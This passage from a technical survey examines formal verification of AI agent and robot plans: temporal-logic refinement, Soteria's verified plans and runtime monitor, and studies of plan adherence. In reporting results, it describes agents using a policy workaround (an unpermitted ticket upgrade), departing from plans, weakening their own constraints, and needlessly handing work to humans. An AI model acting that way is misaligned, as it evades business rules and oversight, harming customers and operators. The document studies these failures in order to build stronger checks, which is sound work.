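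Checking a finished proof is fast. Dafny verified all 37 files in about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, or roughly half a minute each. An agent could run such a check each time it revised its plan, but perhaps not a day-long search for a proof. Its plans would usually need far simpler proofs than a graph algorithm does, though, and a solver might find many of them without hints. If the objective changes, a person has to approve a new contract before the agent can search for another proof.

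## Robot missions: refinement proofs and consistency checks

A Dafny contract describes what is true when a method starts and when it returns, but many robot missions also have requirements about behavior over time. A guard robot has to keep visiting the same rooms, two trucks have to stay apart for a whole journey, and a robotic arm may unload a truck only after the truck has arrived. Engineers state such requirements in temporal logic, which adds the treatment of time that the refund formulas lacked.

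Robotics researchers check decomposed missions in two main ways. Some prove that the subgoals' contracts refine the mission's contract, which is a form of entailment. Others only look for contradictions between a plan and a list of constraints, which is a weaker check that misses more mistakes.

### Requirements over time

The most common version, linear temporal logic, treats time as an endless sequence of steps. Three operators do most of the work:

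- Always p, written G p: p is true at every step from now on.
- Eventually p, written F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- p until q, written p U q: q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.

Engineers can nest these operators. For example, GF p ("always eventually p") means that p keeps happening no matter how long the robot has been running, which makes it suitable for specifying a patrol.

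A formula that looks right can still allow unintended behavior. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should go to the kitchen (k) and then to the fridge (f). A natural formula is F(k ∧ F f), but a robot that goes to the fridge, then the kitchen, then the fridge again also satisfies it. If the robot must not visit the fridge before the kitchen, the formula has to forbid it, as in (¬f U k) ∧ F f.

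### The refinement rule

An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption about the robot's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. Suppose contract C has assumption A and guarantee G, and contract C′ has A′ and G′. C refines C′ if both of these hold:

- A′ ⊨ A: C assumes no more than C′ does.
- G ⊨ G′: C guarantees no less than C′ does.

(Each guarantee here has the form "if the assumption holds, then …", so a contract promises nothing when its assumption fails.)

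Checking a decomposition means combining the subgoals' contracts into C and taking the objective's contract as C′. The second condition is then the completeness test, while the first is new. Suppose a robot must greet visitors day and night, and its subgoal for detecting them assumes that the lights are on. That subgoal may guarantee all the detection the objective needs, but the objective's contract doesn't assume that the lights are on. Adding a subgoal that keeps them on would solve this, because the combined contract need not assume what one of its parts guarantees.

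In *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning*, Mallozzi, Incer and colleagues (2022) apply the rule to a robot that patrols a shop. The mission uses a coarse map with a front, a back and an entrance. The robot's ready-made skills use a detailed map, where L1, L3 and L4 are in the front, L2 is the entrance and L5 is the back.

| | In plain language | In logic |
|---|---|---|
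| O | The robot keeps returning to the front | GF front |
| S1 | The robot keeps returning to L1 | GF L1 |
| S2 | The robot keeps returning to L3 | GF L3 |
| D | L1 and L3 are in the front | G(L1 → front) ∧ G(L3 → front) |

None of these contracts has an assumption, so only the guarantees matter. The researchers' tool, CR³, uses a model checker to confirm that S1, S2 and D entail O. S1 and D alone entail O, so the decomposition fails van Lamsweerde's minimality test.

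A stricter mission requires the robot to alternate between front and back, starting at the front. The best candidate in the tool's library is a pair of subgoals: keep returning to L3, and keep returning to L5. These subgoals don't refine the mission, because a robot that starts in the back can satisfy both and still break the required order.

CR³ can then automatically compute the missing part, the weakest contract that would complete the refinement. When there are no assumptions, this contract amounts to "if the subgoals hold, the objective holds". Someone still has to find a subgoal that makes that statement true. In the example, a second library supplies a subgoal that requires the robot to alternate between L3 and L5, starting at L3.

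Mallozzi and colleagues conclude that the three contracts together refine the mission, but their map seems to allow a counterexample. A robot that starts in L1 and steps to L3 spends two steps in a row in the front. The mission's formula forbids this, but none of the three contracts does. The subgoals concern two locations, while the objective concerns every location in the front. This gap resembles the one between orders and customers in the refund plan.

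CR³ also has a repair mode, which changes the mission to fit the subgoals. One mission requires the robot to greet people in the same step as it detects them, but the library only offers a greeting one step later, so the tool rewrites the mission to require the later greeting. An AI agent that could rewrite its mission this way could make almost any plan acceptable.

### CROME: contracts for a changing mission

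CROME is a related tool for missions whose requirements depend on circumstances. In *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts*, Mallozzi, Nuzzo and colleagues (2023) demonstrate it on a robot that patrols regions 1 and 2 by day and regions 3 and 4 by night. The robot must greet anyone it detects immediately, and by day it must also register them in the next step. A designer writes these requirements as four goals, each with a contract and a context (day, night or always), and can use 22 ready-made patterns to write the formulas.

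CROME arranges the goals in a graph. It combines the goals that apply by day into one contract and those that apply by night into another, then joins the two at the top of the graph. A synthesis program turns each combined contract into a controller that satisfies it by construction. Other controllers move the robot between areas when day turns to night or back, and a coordinating program switches among all the controllers.

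The researchers prove that the whole system satisfies the mission if each controller satisfies its contract and the robot can always change areas in time. The proof relies on domain properties: day and night never overlap, each always recurs, and each lasts longer than the robot's longest move between areas.

The graph can also contain refinement links. In this example, though, CROME builds the mission from the four goals and doesn't compare it with a separately stated objective, so every proof would still succeed if the designer forgot a goal.

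CROME's definition of success may also surprise a manager. CROME judges the day contract only on the steps when the day controller is active, skipping the nights. If a robot detects a visitor in the last step of the day, it can register them the next morning, and this still counts as "the next step".

Mallozzi and colleagues divide the mission because synthesis is expensive. Its cost can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. They compared CROME with synthesis from a single formula for the entire patrol mission:

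| | Single formula | CROME |
|---|---|---|
| Building the goal graph | Not needed | 0.54 s |
| Synthesizing the patrol controllers | 35.6 s | 0.14 s |
| Synthesizing the controllers for changing areas | Included above | 0.92 s |
| Total | 35.6 s | 1.60 s |
| States in the patrol controllers | 119 | 5 and 3 |

Building the graph required 21 logical checks, so checking a graph of this size takes very little time. But the evaluation covers only this one mission, and Mallozzi and colleagues leave larger industrial cases to future work. A designer also still has to choose the goals and write their contracts.

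### Dai and colleagues: comparing a plan with constraints

CR³ tests contracts for consistency as well as refinement, but consistency is a much weaker condition. In the shop patrol, the consistency test rejects a mission that puts the robot in the front and the back at the same moment. But "keep returning to L3 and L5" is consistent with the mission to alternate between front and back, because a robot following that instruction might happen to alternate.

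Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, rely on a test of this weaker kind. In their framework, a language model turns a mission described in plain language into a task tree and a list of constraints. The tree splits the mission into subtasks that run in sequence or in parallel. The constraints are written in signal temporal logic, which can also express deadlines in seconds and conditions on measurements such as distance. An algorithm looks for contradictions between the tree and the constraints on its tasks. A control synthesizer, which has models of how the machines move, then searches for an execution that follows the tree and satisfies all the constraints.

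In the paper's main example, two trucks must drive to their destinations in parallel, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least 1 metre apart. After both have arrived, a robotic arm must unload truck 1 and then truck 2. Truck 1 goes from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and truck 2 from (0, 10) to (10, 0), with coordinates in metres, and both travel at 1 metre per second.

The model's first tree ran the transport and the unloading in parallel. But one of its constraints stated that whenever the arm has begun to pick up truck 1's load, truck 1 must have finished its journey:

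G(Begun(pick1) → Finished(move1))

The algorithm finds the contradiction as follows:

1. It gives every subtask a start and a finish, and orders these events as far as the tree allows. Parallel subtasks start together, a subtask in a sequence starts when the previous one finishes, and every subtask takes some time.
2. For each event, and for each interval between ordered events, it assigns a value to "Begun" and "Finished". The value is true if the tree guarantees that the event has happened, false if the event can't have happened yet, and unknown otherwise.
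3. It combines these values by the rules of three-valued logic. For example, "false and unknown" is false, while "true or unknown" is true.
4. If a constraint comes out false at the start of the mission, it sends the constraint back to the model, which may revise the tree, the constraints or both.

In the first tree, the arm starts picking up the load immediately, so Begun(pick1) is true. Truck 1 needs time to drive, so Finished(move1) is still false. The constraint is therefore false, and the model can correct the tree by putting the unloading after the transport.

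The corrected tree passed, but the trucks would have collided at (5, 5), where their direct routes cross. The synthesizer reported the broken separation constraint and the two journeys involved. The model then sent truck 2 on a detour of about 37 metres, which made it miss the deadline. Its next attempt gave each truck a 20-metre route with one right-angle turn. The trucks now use the same stretch of road at different times and stay at least about 7 metres apart, though they arrive exactly at the deadline.

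### Results in seven scenes

Dai and colleagues built seven scenes. These involve stacking blocks, flying drones through rooms in a set order, preparing breakfast, rescuing people after an earthquake, moving and unloading trucks, and doing chores in two simulated homes. Each scene has four objectives of increasing difficulty, and each model tried every objective five times, making 140 runs per model.

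With GPT-5, the synthesizer found an execution in 91.4% of runs. Scripts and manual inspection confirmed that the execution satisfied the original mission in 87.9% of runs. The framework therefore presented 5 of its 17 failures as successes, four of them in the breakfast scene. Dai and colleagues call the gap small, but it accounts for nearly a third of the failures.

The researchers also switched off parts of the framework to see how much each contributed. The table shows the share of runs that satisfied the original mission.

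| Version | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full framework | 76.4% | 87.9% | 81.4% |
| No check of the task constraints | 73.6% | 73.6% | 78.6% |
| Model told only that an error occurred | 65.0% | 63.6% | 58.6% |
| No replanning after synthesis fails | 42.1% | 54.3% | 50.0% |

Replanning after a failed synthesis added more than 30 percentage points for every model. The consistency check added 14 points for GPT-5 but only about 3 for each of the other two models, a difference of four runs each that could be chance. Even the 14-point gain may overstate the value of looking for contradictions, because the version without the check also lacked a test for badly formed constraints.

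The comparison with earlier systems covers only the two simulated homes. With GPT-5, the framework succeeded in 90% of runs in one home and 100% in the other. SMART-LLM, which has a language model write the robots' program directly, succeeded in 80% in both and took less than half the time. It did far worse with the other two language models, partly because of formatting errors and time limits. A third system, NL2HLTL2PLAN, never succeeded, but Dai and colleagues attribute this to failures in converting its routes into commands for the simulator.

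### What a consistency check lets through

An entailment check tests whether P, D ⊨ K, where P is the plan, D the domain properties and K the constraints; that is, whether every way of carrying out the plan satisfies the constraints. The algorithm of Dai and colleagues, by contrast, accepts a plan if at least one timing that the tree permits satisfies all the constraints.

Suppose a constraint requires truck 1 to arrive before truck 2. The trucks travel in parallel, so the tree allows either order. The constraint evaluates to unknown, and the plan passes. An entailment check would reject it, because a run in which truck 2 arrives first is a counterexample.

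Every constraint with a deadline, such as 20 seconds, also comes out as unknown because the tree contains no durations, so rejecting all unknowns would block many good plans. The framework leaves them to the synthesizer, which looks for at least one execution that satisfies every constraint on the list. This is reasonable if the robots then follow that execution and the models of their movements are accurate.

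Neither stage can enforce a requirement that is missing from both the tree and the constraints. The constraint above covers only truck 1's journey, although the mission is to unload after both trucks have arrived. Suppose the model wrote no constraint requiring truck 2 to arrive before unloading, and its tree started the unloading as soon as truck 1 arrived. The algorithm would find no contradiction and the synthesizer would find an execution, but the arm might start unloading while truck 2 was still on the road.

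Dai and colleagues observed a failure of this kind. After a report of a collision, the model sometimes made the trucks drive one after the other. This was safe and the synthesizer accepted it, but the mission had called for them to drive in parallel. (A 20-second deadline would have exposed the change, because the two direct journeys take 28 seconds in turn, but only if that deadline was still among the constraints.)

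Such omissions are more likely because one model writes both the tree and the constraints. If it misreads the mission, the two may well be consistent but wrong. The model can also resolve a contradiction by weakening the constraint, which the Dafny systems prevent by locking the specification. Having a person or a different model write the constraints would make shared mistakes less likely, and a person could approve them before planning begins. The constraints would then stay fixed during planning, which would make an entailment check against them more useful.

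### LIMP: deriving the plan from the specification

A planner can also construct its plan from the specification, so that no one has to compare the two afterwards. CROME does this with formulas that people write. LIMP (Language Instruction grounding for Motion Planning), which Quartey describes in his dissertation, does it with formulas that a language model writes:

1. The model translates an instruction into temporal logic, then rewrites the formula in terms of the robot's skills, which are to go near an object, pick it up and release it.
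2. Image-recognition models find the objects in pictures the robot has taken. If several match, the system uses descriptions such as "in front of the whiteboard" to choose between them.
3. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a network of states that records which parts of the task the robot has completed.
4. A planner chooses a path through the automaton to a state where the task is complete. It turns each step into a movement or a skill, and treats any area the instruction forbids as an obstacle.

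The resulting plan satisfies the formula if the map and the models of the robot's actions are right. The planner can't leave out a subgoal that the formula requires. The formula itself may still misstate the instruction, a problem that Amazon's policy formalizer also has to address.

Quartey and his co-authors tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. They compared it with NLMap-SayCan, where a language model chooses a sequence of skills, and Code-as-Policies, where a language model writes a program. All three used a 2023 version of GPT-4. They counted a plan as successful if it met every requirement in the instruction.

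| Type of instruction | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code-as-Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, structured phrasing (25) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detailed descriptions of objects (24) | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex or indirect language (25) | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Complex order and avoidance (37) | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Order and spatial descriptions (39) | 79% | 38% | 38% |

LIMP did best on tasks where order and avoidance mattered, which is where a formula is most useful. It did worse than NLMap-SayCan on indirect requests, such as asking for something a fruit lover would like, because LIMP's translation method isn't designed to work out which objects would satisfy the request.

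In the group with complex order and avoidance, LIMP put the steps in the order the user intended for only 76% of the instructions. Since the planner follows the formula by construction, most of the ordering errors probably came from the translation. LIMP therefore lets the user inspect the translation before the robot moves. A rule-based program describes the automaton in English, and if the user corrects the description, the language model tries the translation again. The results above don't include any corrections. Inspection could catch mistakes like the one in the kitchen formula, whose automaton has a loop that lets the robot visit the fridge before the kitchen.

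LIMP handles only tasks that the robot can finish, so it couldn't express CROME's endless patrol. It also assumes that the mapped surroundings don't change, which becomes false as soon as the robot moves an object.

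## Soteria: verified plans for airline and retail agents

Customer-service agents have to do things in the right order. An airline's agent, for example, must check that a passenger hasn't already flown part of a trip before it cancels the booking. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to prove that an agent's plan obeys such rules before the agent acts, and then checks each action as the agent takes it. The proofs cover only the rules, so a plan can pass every check and still not do what the customer asked.

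### From a policy document to formal rules

Setup happens once for each business. A language model reads the policy document and tool descriptions, then drafts a contract for each tool, a set of policy rules, and ready-made plans for standard procedures such as cancellations. People compare the rules with the policy clause by clause, correct them, and add any that are missing.

Tool contracts work like those in Dafny. A payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number in return. Policy rules cover whole sequences of tool calls. The rule about flown flights reads:

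∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Here c and c′ stand for tool calls, and ≺ means "happens before". Before every cancellation, a check on the same reservation must have confirmed that the passenger has flown none of its flights. Rules can also require the data in one call to come from an earlier one. For example, a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't make it up.

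### Checking a cancellation plan

The agent writes its plan in a small formal language. The plan is what He and colleagues call a guarded transition system, a network of states in which each move to another state involves at most one tool call. A move can have a guard, which is a condition that must hold before the agent makes the move. A plan ends in an accepting state if the agent has completed the task, or in a halting state if it can't safely continue.

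In the paper's main example, a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123, and the airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent proposes this plan:

| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Get the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Compute the hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | None | Cancel if the hours are at most 24, otherwise Not permitted |
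| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |
| Done | None | Accepting |
| Not permitted | None | Halting |

The plan never checks for flown flights. To find such errors, Soteria works out what must be true at each state, given the guards on the way there and the postconditions of the tools the agent has called. It then translates three kinds of check into Dafny:

- **Preconditions.** What is true at a state, together with the guard, must entail the precondition of the tool that the agent calls next. At Cancel, for instance, the agent has found the reservation and knows that the booking is at most 24 hours old.
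- **Progress.** It must be possible to reach every state, and at least one guard must always allow a move onward. The example passes, because the hours are either at most 24 or more than 24.
- **Policy compliance.** Every path through the plan must satisfy every rule. For this check, Dafny keeps an imaginary log of the tool calls, with their order, inputs and results, and tests the rules on the log at the end of each path.

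The example fails the last check. On the path to Done, the log contains a cancellation but no flown-flight check, so the rule is false. The path to Not permitted satisfies the rule because it contains no cancellation. Soteria rejects the plan and reports which rule failed to the planner, the language model that wrote the plan. A correct version calls the flown-flight tool, then cancels only if the result is true.

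If the planner can't produce a plan that passes every check after eight retries, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove. Plans can't loop back to an earlier state, so the verifier doesn't have to prove that a loop ends.

Standard procedures become sub-plans, which the planner can use like tools. Each sub-plan has its own contract, and Soteria checks the larger plan using only that contract. For the request "cancel my reservation and refund me", the planner connects a cancellation sub-plan to a refund sub-plan without writing out the steps of either.

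Sub-plans made verification much easier in a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks. With them, 65 of 68 planning turns produced a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The median plan also shrank from 11 states to 8, and the share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%. Without sub-plans, the planner often kept breaking the same rules across retries, because fixing the violations meant redesigning the plan. With sub-plans, most of the remaining errors were syntax errors, which are easier to fix.

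### Enforcing the rules while the agent acts

A verified plan doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the agent may ignore it. Soteria shows the agent the plan as a flowchart and removes branches as results rule them out, but normally lets the agent call any tool. Before each call runs, a separate program called the monitor adds it to the real log and tests the relevant rules. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 without the flown-flight check, the monitor blocks the call and reports which check is missing. The agent can then look at the plan to see how to continue.

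Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. Blocking actions can't enforce these rules, because the agent hasn't broken the rule when it writes the file. Soteria checks during planning that every path includes the later action, and the monitor checks again at the end of the task.

The monitor also checks each tool's result against the tool's postcondition. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation whose status isn't "cancelled", Soteria stops the run, because any proof that relied on the tool's contract may be wrong. This check can catch some false domain properties and some subgoals that the agent didn't achieve, which an entailment check can't detect. VeriMAP, a planning system for teams of agents, also checks each subtask's results against conditions written by a language model.

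However, a postcondition in Soteria covers only a tool's inputs and return value. A refund tool could return a valid confirmation number for a refund that will never reach Ben's expired card. The file rule is better in this respect because reading the file back separately shows what the agent wrote. Errors such as network timeouts are also a risk, because Soteria lets the agent retry after one even though the original action may have gone through. This is how Ana was charged twice.

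### Obeying the policy without fulfilling the request

He and colleagues define a successful run by two conditions. "Conformance" means that every call met its precondition and the run satisfied every rule. "Utility" means that the final state of the world is what the customer's task called for. For the request to cancel RES123, they write the utility condition as a formula requiring the reservation's status in the database to be "cancelled". This formula is the objective, and a proof that the plan entails it would be a proper entailment check, but none of Soteria's three checks uses it.

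Suppose the customer asks for a cancellation and a refund, and the planner includes only the cancellation sub-plan. Every precondition holds, the plan can't get stuck, and it breaks no rule, because no rule requires the agent to grant a refund. Soteria would approve the plan, and the customer would not get the refund. The completeness test in KAOS is meant to find this kind of missing subgoal.

The checks can also miss wrongful refusals. Under a sub-plan's contract, the agent must either complete the request or safely deny it. The rules limit when the agent may cancel a reservation, but they never require it to cancel one. The airline's full policy also allows cancellation if the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class or the passenger has insurance. The corrected plan above still tests only the 24-hour limit, so it would pass all three checks even though it would refuse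 to cancel for a business-class passenger who booked last week.

Each of the 98 rules that He and colleagues wrote for their experiments applies only when the agent calls a particular tool. An agent that calls no tools satisfies them all, and a plan that goes straight to a halting state would pass every check.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, where a language model plays the customer, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and other software. They compared it with four alternatives. The first was an agent with the policy in its instructions but no enforcement. The other three were NeMo Guardrails, which has a language model judge each action, and AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which check actions against formal rules at run time.

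The table gives the share of tasks each model completed without breaking a rule. The first figure is for the best alternative and the second is for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
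| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria had no rule violations with any model, and none of the alternatives conformed on more than 93% of tasks. But the researchers measured conformance with the same rules that the monitor enforces, so a score of 100% mainly shows that the monitor works. High conformance is also weak evidence that an agent completes its tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini on Toolathlon, AgentSpec conformed on 93% of tasks but succeeded on none.

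Raw completion, which counts tasks whether or not the agent obeyed the rules, is a better measure of whether the agent does what the customer asked, and Soteria's results on it are mixed. Opus completed 53.5% of the retail tasks without enforcement and 90.4% with Soteria. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 13 tasks (30.2%) without enforcement but only 8 (18.6%) with Soteria. It had obeyed the rules in only 5 of those 13, so Soteria still scored higher on the combined measure. GPT-5.4-mini completed 60% of the airline tasks with either Soteria or AgentSpec.

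The large gain on retail seems to come from having a concrete plan. Without one, Opus took the necessary action, such as exchanging an item, in only 57% of the tasks that required one. In 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a human. In one of these, it made 11 lookups and found everything it needed for an exchange, but still transferred the customer. With Soteria, it always took the necessary action. The experiments didn't test Opus with an unverified plan, so it's unclear how much verification contributed.

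They did separate the components for two other models on the airline tasks, adding one at a time:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

With verification alone, GPT-5.4-mini gained one task and Gemini gained none. Most of the improvement came from the monitor, especially for Gemini. Adding the monitor left Gemini's raw completion rate at 62%, so the monitor made Gemini obey the rules in tasks it would have completed anyway.

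The smaller differences may be chance. In five runs of GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, limited to three planning retries to save money, Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec's 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. These results suggest that Soteria's advantage over a good rule-based monitor is in conformance, where AgentSpec averaged 91.2%. Whether Soteria also completes more requests with this model is uncertain.

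Soteria costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without enforcement, and a retail task cost $0.64 instead of $0.37. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and planning also reduced wasted steps, so the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43. The delay is modest. With every model, half of the planning turns took less than about three seconds.

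### How faithful the rules are

Formalizing the policy took a few hours for each benchmark, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the model's drafts. This produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. Developers can reuse the rules for every later task, so the effort is small compared with writing the proofs for a program like seL4.

While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected some mistranslated rules and added missing ones. The published set still seems to have gaps. For instance, the airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One rule accepts either amount and another accepts either kind of disruption, but neither ties the amount to the kind of disruption, so an agent could pay $100 for a delay and still count as conforming.

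Another gap appears in a task where GPT-5.4-mini, without enforcement, upgraded a ticket to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. The benchmark gave full marks because the final database matched the expected one. He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, and note that the agent never checked whether any flights had already been flown, which the monitor would have required. But the published rules appear to allow the upgrade itself, provided the agent charges a card on file and looks up the reservation again before cancelling.

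### Classical planning checks the goal

Researchers in automated planning have long checked whether a plan reaches its goal. They usually describe a problem in PDDL, with one file for the available actions and another for the starting situation and the goal. A program called VAL then simulates the plan. As *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) explains, VAL checks that the agent can carry out each action and that the final state matches the goal. If s₀ is the starting state, sᵢ the state after action aᵢ, and G the goal, a plan of n actions must satisfy two conditions:

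- sᵢ₋₁ ⊨ precondition of aᵢ, for every action
- sₙ ⊨ G

Suppose a truck has to take a package from Paris to London. The plan "load the package, drive to London" satisfies the first condition but not the second, because the package is still on the truck. VAL would reject it, and adding "unload the package" would fix it.

The second condition is the completeness test in a simple form. In basic PDDL, the starting state is fixed and each action has a single outcome, so a plan can run only one way, and simulating that run is enough to prove that the plan achieves the goal. Soteria's plans are harder to check because they branch on facts that the agent learns during the run.

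LLM+P applied this approach to language models in 2023. The model translates a request into PDDL, and a conventional planner finds a plan. LLM-Modulo generalized the idea of having a language model propose plans and external programs check them. Researchers built on both ideas in 2025 and 2026:

- The method in *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025), called PDDL-Instruct, trains a model with feedback from VAL, including whether the plan reached the goal.
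- *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL's verdict directly as a reward in training.
- *SCOPE* (2026) gives the model a list of the goals that its plan leaves unmet, so that it can revise the plan.
- *PDDLCoder* (2026) lets an agent write the PDDL files itself, with VAL and a conventional planner as tools for testing them.

Models have also become much better at finding valid plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new planning problems and checked every answer with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231. Some of its plans had hundreds of steps. These results contradict earlier claims that language models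 can't plan, although the conventional planners needed far less computing power.

These models received the goal and the rules of the world in PDDL. An agent that receives a request in English also has to write the goal correctly. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on the Planetarium benchmark, nearly all the PDDL that language models wrote was valid syntax, but only 24.8–34.2% of it had the right meaning. Those results probably come from older models. In experiments, researchers can detect such errors by running VAL on a correct reference version of the problem, but a deployed agent has no such reference.

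Some recent systems for household robots leave the goal out of the check. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with about 250 lines of rules that test only whether each action is possible. The rules would stop a robot from picking up a potato in a closed fridge, but they wouldn't catch a plan that left out the potato, even if the goal required it. The program computes the plan's final state but doesn't compare it with a goal. This limited check still raised the share of steps that worked in a simulator by up to 11 percentage points.

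Bui and colleagues also found that checking the goal can be unreliable. Their program for testing whether the simulated robot had achieved its goal accepted only 8% of the reference plans, so they don't rely on its results.

Soteria could add a goal check without a new kind of verifier. Dafny already tests the rules at the end of each path, so it could also test there whether the reservation is cancelled, provided that the tool contracts describe what each tool changes. A further condition would prevent unjustified refusals by allowing a halting state only if the policy forbids the request. Developers could write such conditions once for each standard procedure and have people review them, as they do with the rules. But someone or something would still have to work out which procedures each customer's message calls for. If a language model does this and overlooks the refund, the check won't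 detect that it's missing from the plan.

### Agents that depart from their plans

An entailment proof also assumes that the agent will carry out the plan. Yu and Zhao (2026) object in *4D-ARE* that goal-oriented methods such as KAOS were designed for agents that behave consistently, but language models are probabilistic. They add that these methods treat obstacles as exceptions, while agents built on language models need explicit prohibitions from the start. They propose instead interviewing experts and compiling what the agent should know and must not do into its instructions.

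A real failure prompted this work. A bank manager asked an agent why a region had met only 80% of its target. The agent retrieved the right data but replied with more figures instead of explaining the cause. An entailment check would have helped only if someone had first specified what counted as an explanation.

Yu and Zhao acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary. They tested their method on 20 questions that they had written to show its effects, and a single rater scored the answers. Prohibited statements fell from an average of 2.1 per answer to 0.1. This suggests that clear instructions help, but they don't make a language model consistent.

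Their objection makes a proof about a plan less useful, because agents often depart from their plans. It doesn't undermine the entailment condition, which doesn't depend on whether the agent achieves its subgoals. KAOS also allows for human agents, who aren't very consistent either.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, which repairs software. Its instructions include a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers scored each run on the share of phases it included (p), the share in the right order (o), and how far it kept to phases in the plan (f). The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

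compliance = (p · o · f)^(1/3)

Compliance varied by model. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but often left out phases or changed their order. Runs that fixed the bug tended to follow the plan more closely. This doesn't prove that compliance caused the success, since a hard bug can make an agent both abandon its plan and fail. But removing the plan lowered the success rate, and repeating the plan every five steps raised it. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, so checking the plan first matters more when agents follow it more closely.

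These agents followed a plan someone else had written. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) instead asked three models to write their own plans and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether each run included all the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

| Benchmark | Runs that kept to the plan |
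|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28–45% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12–25% |
| WebArena (websites) | 42–68% |

Models followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven. The exact figures are uncertain because the program's verdicts agreed only modestly with those of two human annotators, and the annotators agreed no better with each other.

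Soteria's results fit this pattern. GPT-5.4-mini almost always had a verified plan once the planner could use sub-plans, yet without the monitor it still broke a rule in 20% of the airline tasks. In most of those tasks, it probably departed from a plan that would have obeyed the rules.

The monitor solves this problem for prohibitions, because it can block a forbidden action whether or not the agent is following its plan. It can't ensure that the agent meets the objective. If an agent drops the refund from its plan, there is no forbidden action to block, and a proof that the original plan included everything the objective requires no longer applies.

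For high-stakes work, Soteria has a strict mode that runs only fully verified plans and allows only the tool calls available in the plan at the current state. An entailment proof would be much more useful in this mode than in Soteria's more flexible mode. But strict mode can block harmless actions. If a customer also asks about reservation RES456 while the agent is about to cancel RES123, it blocks the lookup. The main reported results are for the more flexible mode.

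Oota and colleagues' experiments suggest that holding an agent to a fixed plan brings only part of the possible benefit. With DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in 48% of tasks when it could ignore its plan and 56% when software made it follow the plan without changes. It reached 63% when it could revise the remaining steps after each one, and 84% when a coordinating program divided the task into subgoals and assigned them to separate workers. A version that tried several plans and chose the best result reached 92%, partly because it had more attempts. An agent that revises its plan after every step would need a new proof each time. Soteria already verifies a new plan after every customer message, which is why its conversations cost more.

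A language-model judge could not easily replace the proofs either. When Oota and colleagues had one rate the quality of the ALFWorld plans, its ratings were almost unrelated to which tasks succeeded, with correlations of at most 0.18.

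## Amazon's policy formalizer: from plain language to logic

A proof about a plan starts from a formula for the objective. As Acar and Goldweber (2026) point out in *Safe Autoformalization*, no proof can show that this formula is faithful to the objective as stated in plain language. Amazon Web Services sells a tool that translates plain language into logic automatically, with optional human review. The tool checks chatbots' answers rather than agents' plans, but it has the same translation problem.

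### One instruction, several objectives

At 3 p.m. a manager tells an agent, "Reply to all urgent customer emails today." The instruction doesn't define "urgent" or settle when today ends. Two people might formalize it like this:

| | In plain language | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| O₁ | Every email marked high priority has a reply before midnight | ∀m (Flagged(m) → ∃r (Reply(r, m) ∧ sent(r) < 24:00)) |
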